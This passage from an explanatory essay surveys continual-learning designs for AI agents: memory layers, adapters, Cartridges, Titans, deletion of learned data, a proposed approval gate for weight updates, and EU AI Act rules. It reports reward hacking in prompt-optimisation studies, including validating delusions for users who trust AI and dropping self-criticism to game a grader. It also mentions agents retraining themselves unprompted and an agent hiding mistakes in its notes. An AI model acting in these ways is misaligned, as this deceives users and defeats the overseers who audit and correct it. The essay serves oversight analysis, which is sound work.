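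A model like this would suit the private code, which would be one entry among others. It doesn't help with the refund habit, which isn't a fact to look up. It may also combine poorly with weight updates, because the search keys come from the model's internal numbers and further training could leave 240 million keys out of date. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the database after such training.

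### Adapters and memory slots

An adapter can only be removed whole, so the simplest way to keep lessons separate is to train one adapter for each. The shop could have one for refunds and another for deliveries. It could then remove either without retraining, but the software would have to pick the right adapters for every message. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists selecting the wrong module, conflicts between merged modules and long-term drift among the problems with such designs.

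A single adapter also has parts. The common type with 65,536 numbers is a sum of eight simple grids, each made from one column b and one row aᵀ:

Δ = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b₈a₈ᵀ

Subtracting one of these grids leaves the other seven unchanged. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) uses such parts as memory locations and treats keeping, expiring and overwriting their contents as something a system can learn. But its locations can be reused, and removing one that two lessons share damages both lessons.

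Memory layers offer many more locations. In Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the model has 1.3 billion weights outside the memory, and one of its layers looks up entries in a table of a million slots. Each slot holds a list of 1,024 numbers, and each token of text uses only 128 slots. To add a fact, the researchers update the slots that the new text uses often and other text uses rarely. They score slot i as

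s(i) = (c(i) / Σc) · log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, Σc is the total for all slots, and b(i) is how many of B batches of ordinary text use it. Suppose a slot gets 20 of the 10,000 uses in the new text, and 9 of 1,000 ordinary batches use it. Its score is 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.009. If the new text uses a slot 200 times but every ordinary batch uses it too, the slot scores zero and the update does not change it.

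After a model with memory layers learned 1,000 trivia facts, its score on a different set of questions fell by 11 percent. The fall was 71 percent with an adapter and 89 percent with ordinary training of all the weights. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights and also found less forgetting than with full training. But they had to discard some of the model's original layers and retrain it to write coherently again. A developer who did this to a released model would need to repeat its safety tests.

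Neither group tested deletion. A developer could save each slot's contents before an update and restore them later. This works perfectly if nothing else has changed those slots since, but later updates will probably have changed some of them. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, whose contents nobody can read. If each of 1,000 facts changed 500 of the million slots at random, about 39 percent of the slots for any one fact would also hold changes from another (1 − 0.9995⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.39). Related facts would probably overlap more.

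### Compressing documents into a file of numbers

Cartridges, which Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues introduced in *Cartridges* (2025), are closer to the saved cache that the shop could make from 500 tickets. An ordinary saved cache can take up far more space than the text it was made from. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache made by training.

The software has the model generate practice conversations about a document, then adjusts the numbers in the small cache until the frozen model answers as it would with the full document in its context window. This is context distillation again, but the result goes into a separate file and the model's weights stay the same. Cartridges performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, and the model could use several together without retraining.

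The shop could train one Cartridge on its delivery manual and another on its returns policy, then delete either one separately. To correct a sentence, it would have to edit the source document and retrain that Cartridge. If it put 500 customers' tickets into one Cartridge, it couldn't remove one customer's tickets without retraining, so it would have to decide in advance what it might later want to delete separately. It would also have to keep the source text to find out what the Cartridge should contain and to train a new one when it changes models.

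### Networks that learn while they read

Some networks update part of their weights during ordinary use. In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni describe a model with a memory module that is itself a small neural network. For each piece of text, the module tries to predict a value v from a key k. The worse its prediction, the more its weights M change:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

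The error ℓ is the squared distance between the prediction and v. S is the change the module makes. It includes some of the previous change, so text that follows a surprise also affects the memory. α sets how much old memory fades. In tests, the model could find items hidden in texts of more than two million tokens.

Hope, from *Nested Learning* (2025) by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, extends this idea by combining a version of Titans that learns how to change its own update rule with several groups of weights that update at different speeds. The fast groups adapt to the current text, while the slow ones keep information for longer.

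Deleting a single memory from such a module is difficult because each update depends on the ones before it. For example, a module might store one number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new value. Learning 8 moves it to 4, and then learning 4 leaves it at 4. Subtracting 4 to undo the first update gives 0, but a module that had learned only the second value would hold 2.

Subtraction works if a memory simply adds its lessons together. If one lesson adds 8 and another adds 4, subtracting 8 from the total leaves the 4 that the second lesson would have produced alone. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) reports a test of this with a numerical store that held five facts at a time. After the subtraction, recall of the deleted fact fell to the level of guessing, 3.8 percent, and the other four facts were unharmed. Facts are therefore easy to erase from this store, even though people can't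 read it. But the software needs the original text to calculate what to subtract, so someone must still have a copy of a secret to delete it.

With Titans, a developer could save the memory module's state before each session. To remove a secret, they could restore the state saved before the session that contained it, and could then replay that session without the secret. This works well enough for a recent memory, but removing one that is months old means either replaying every session since or losing what the module learned from them.

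### Learning in written instructions

None of these designs would show the shop the refund habit. Prompt optimisation might, because it turns rewards into written instructions instead of weight changes. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested it in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* with GEPA, which evolves an agent's instructions.

GEPA rewrites a model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. The model attempts a batch of tasks with the current instructions. A second model, usually more capable, reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, the software tests it on separate tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates. The software then picks a candidate to improve further, favouring those that do best on some of the tasks.

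Biddulph and Carroll rewarded bad behaviour to see whether the instructions would reveal it. In one setting, the model received more reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI. Biddulph's summary, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), gives an example of the resulting instructions, which divide users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and tell the model to debunk the first group's suspicions and validate the second's. Models trained by reinforcement learning also learned to treat the two groups differently, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned the user's trust in AI.

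A second setting asked the model to build a chain of words and criticise its own answer. The grader read this criticism, so the model earned more by leaving it out. Biddulph and Carroll had another model edit the optimised instructions, either with a description of this trick or with only a general definition of cheating:

| Instructions | Answers without genuine self-criticism | Score on what the researchers wanted (0 to 1) |
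|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Edited with the trick described | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Edited with a general definition | 43.4% | 0.412 |

The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two settings. Here the editor left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look like harmless style rules unless you know that users had asked for criticism. Someone reviewing the shop's instructions could make the same mistake with a line about keeping customers happy.

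Most of the GEPA runs were also told to look for ways to exploit the reward. Without that hint, only one word-chain run learned to cheat often. Its instructions revealed the trick in 32 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for similar runs with the hint and 1 percent for the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. The instructions may also omit bad behaviour that the model already shows without them. In rare cases, leftover phrases still encouraged cheating after the editor had removed the main description of it.

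Reinforcement learning achieved a higher reward than this method in two of the three settings, though it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts. A single prompt can also hold only a limited amount of information, and all the experiments used the same small model for the tasks. Biddulph and Carroll therefore recommend combining prompts with weight updates.

Still, the shop would have one document to check instead of several hundred tickets. If refunds earned higher ratings, the document might include the instruction "offer a refund to anyone who complains", and the shop could delete that sentence. The shop could also use the method to investigate an adapter it had already trained. Biddulph and Carroll showed GEPA the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the new instructions described some of what that model had learned. The instructions would be incomplete wherever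 the prompted model behaved differently from the trained one.

### Training in only selected skills

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that continual learning needs several kinds of memory. They propose an agent with a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for facts and events. While working, the agent learns by saving experiences and reading them back. Occasionally, when idle, it trains the core model on what it has accumulated. This training is meant to build general skill rather than memorise episodes, and the long gaps between updates should reduce forgetting.

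The paper rates individual items as easy to remove from a store with separate entries, whether text or numerical codes, and difficult to remove from a neural network's shared weights. It is a proposal and reports no experiment. Two of its suggestions would make oversight harder. It favours training on compressed codes over raw records, which would leave an auditor with less to read. It also allows the agent to compress or discard episodes once the core model has absorbed them, and the shop could then no longer repeat the training while leaving out one customer's data.

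*RADE* (2026) likewise keeps recent facts and preferences outside the model, where people can correct or delete them. It adds that any lasting memory needs rules about who may write to it, where each item came from and when items expire, as well as tests against attackers.

These proposals can be combined with the experiments on consolidation into a gate between the store and the weights. Suppose the shop wants its agent to become better at calming angry customers. It could proceed as follows:

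1. **Record provenance.** Every record lists the conversation it came from, and every summary lists its records. Saleh and colleagues showed that such links can make deletion from a store complete when the software tracks all of them. Nobody has shown the same for weights.
2. **Wait.** Records stay in the store for, say, 60 days before they can be used for training. The customer who asked the shop to forget her code on day 30 would then have been in time. This step is only a proposal, and the right length would depend on how soon people usually ask for deletion or notice a bad lesson.
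3. **Approve a written lesson.** The agent describes the skill in a short text, and an employee removes private details and bad advice. Dong and colleagues trained a model on such notes, and Biddulph and Carroll tested the editing of learned instructions. The two steps still need testing together.
4. **Test the lesson before training.** The shop runs its safety tests with the text in the agent's context window. This is ordinary practice for prompts, but a text can be harmless to read and still have unwanted effects as training data.
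5. **Train a copy and test it again.** The shop trains a new adapter, starting from the tested model, and repeats the tests without the text. Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before release, though its tests didn't prevent every bad habit.
6. **Limit the drift.** The shop rejects the adapter if its answers differ too much from those of the tested model. This is mostly a proposal, although many training methods already penalise large changes.
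7. **Save a checkpoint and log the update.** The shop keeps the previous version, along with the list of records, the approved text, the training settings and the test results. Restoring saved weights is routine. Using such a log to retrain an agent without one person's data is feasible for small adapters, but the agents in the nightly training experiments didn't have to do it.

The drift limit should apply to the distance from the version that evaluators tested, not from yesterday's version. Let D be the average total variation distance between the two models' answers to a set of sample requests:

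D(new, tested) ≤ ε

If the shop allowed a distance of 0.01 from one night to the next, the agent could be as far as 0.30 from the tested model after 30 nights. Measuring the distance from the tested model each time prevents this accumulation. The measurement is still weak evidence of how the agent handles requests outside the sample, so an agent that misbehaves only after an unusual phrase could pass.

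The gate's main weakness is its third step, which works only for lessons that someone can write down. An agent can often use those lessons from its store without any training. In the puzzle experiment by Lenton and colleagues, the agent learned something about unfamiliar puzzles from the adapter that it did not learn from written notes. A shop that requires written lessons may therefore lose the skills that justified weight updates. Training on the tickets themselves may provide those skills, but the shop's employee can then no longer see everything the agent is about to learn.

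For such skills, the shop would have to rely more on testing, the drift limit and the option of detaching the adapter. Using a separate adapter for each skill would at least let the shop remove one skill without losing the rest. The adapter for calming angry customers could still pick up the refund habit, since a refund is a good way to calm someone.

### Who may write to the memory?

DeChant would forbid agents to edit their memories, but many current systems depend on it. The choice is partly between a log that only grows and notes that the agent can rewrite:

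| Situation | Append-only log | Editable notes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves something false | The error stays next to the correction | The correction replaces the error |
| The agent tries to hide a mistake | The original entry survives | The evidence may disappear |
| A bad summary loses a detail | The shop can return to the source | The detail may be gone |
| A customer asks for erasure | Someone must override the rule | Someone can delete the line |
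| Six months pass | The log is very long | The notes can stay short |

A shop could keep both a log and a set of short notes, which the agent would write from the log entries, listing the sources for each note. The agent could add to the log but not change it, and could edit the notes freely. When the customer asked the shop to forget her code, a separate program that the agent can't control would remove the log entries containing it and rebuild the notes that used them. The shop could also encrypt each customer's entries with a different key and destroy that key on request, which would make the entries unreadable without altering the rest of the log. Neither method would affect a copy that the agent had put somewhere else.

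Permission to write notes shouldn't include permission to start training or to change the gate. Because the agents in Irregular's experiments sometimes retrained themselves unprompted, the shop should enforce this with access controls, not just instructions to the agent.

The agent can also influence its memory by choosing what to save. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes between managing memory by fixed rules, by decisions a language model makes as it works, and by methods learned from feedback. With a fixed rule, such as saving every tenth ticket, anyone can check why a record is there. But some of the learned methods use reinforcement learning to train a model to manage the memory store. If the shop rewarded this model for high ratings, the model might learn to keep refund tickets and drop the others. Every saved ticket would be readable, but the preference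 for refund tickets would be in the model's weights.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. High-risk uses include judging whether people qualify for credit and sorting job applications, so the rules would cover a bank's agent that assessed loan applicants but probably not the shop's agent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026 under the text adopted in 2024.

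Article 15 of that text requires providers to design learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. This requirement fits a memory store at least as well as a weight update. If the bank's agent saved its own rejections and used them as examples for the next applicant, its outputs would become its inputs without any change to the weights.

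Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Annex IV also requires this documentation to explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements.

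A provider could use this exception for an agent with a narrow set of permitted updates, a drift limit and fixed tests. If the agent could learn anything from its users, the provider would find it much harder to describe in advance how it might change. The exception therefore gives providers of high-risk systems a reason to prefer bounded updates, although the Act sets no numerical limit on drift.

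Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs may contain less than an update log would, because the Act doesn't expressly require a provider to record which customer's conversation taught the agent a particular lesson. It also doesn't expressly require the provider to be able to remove that lesson without affecting the others.
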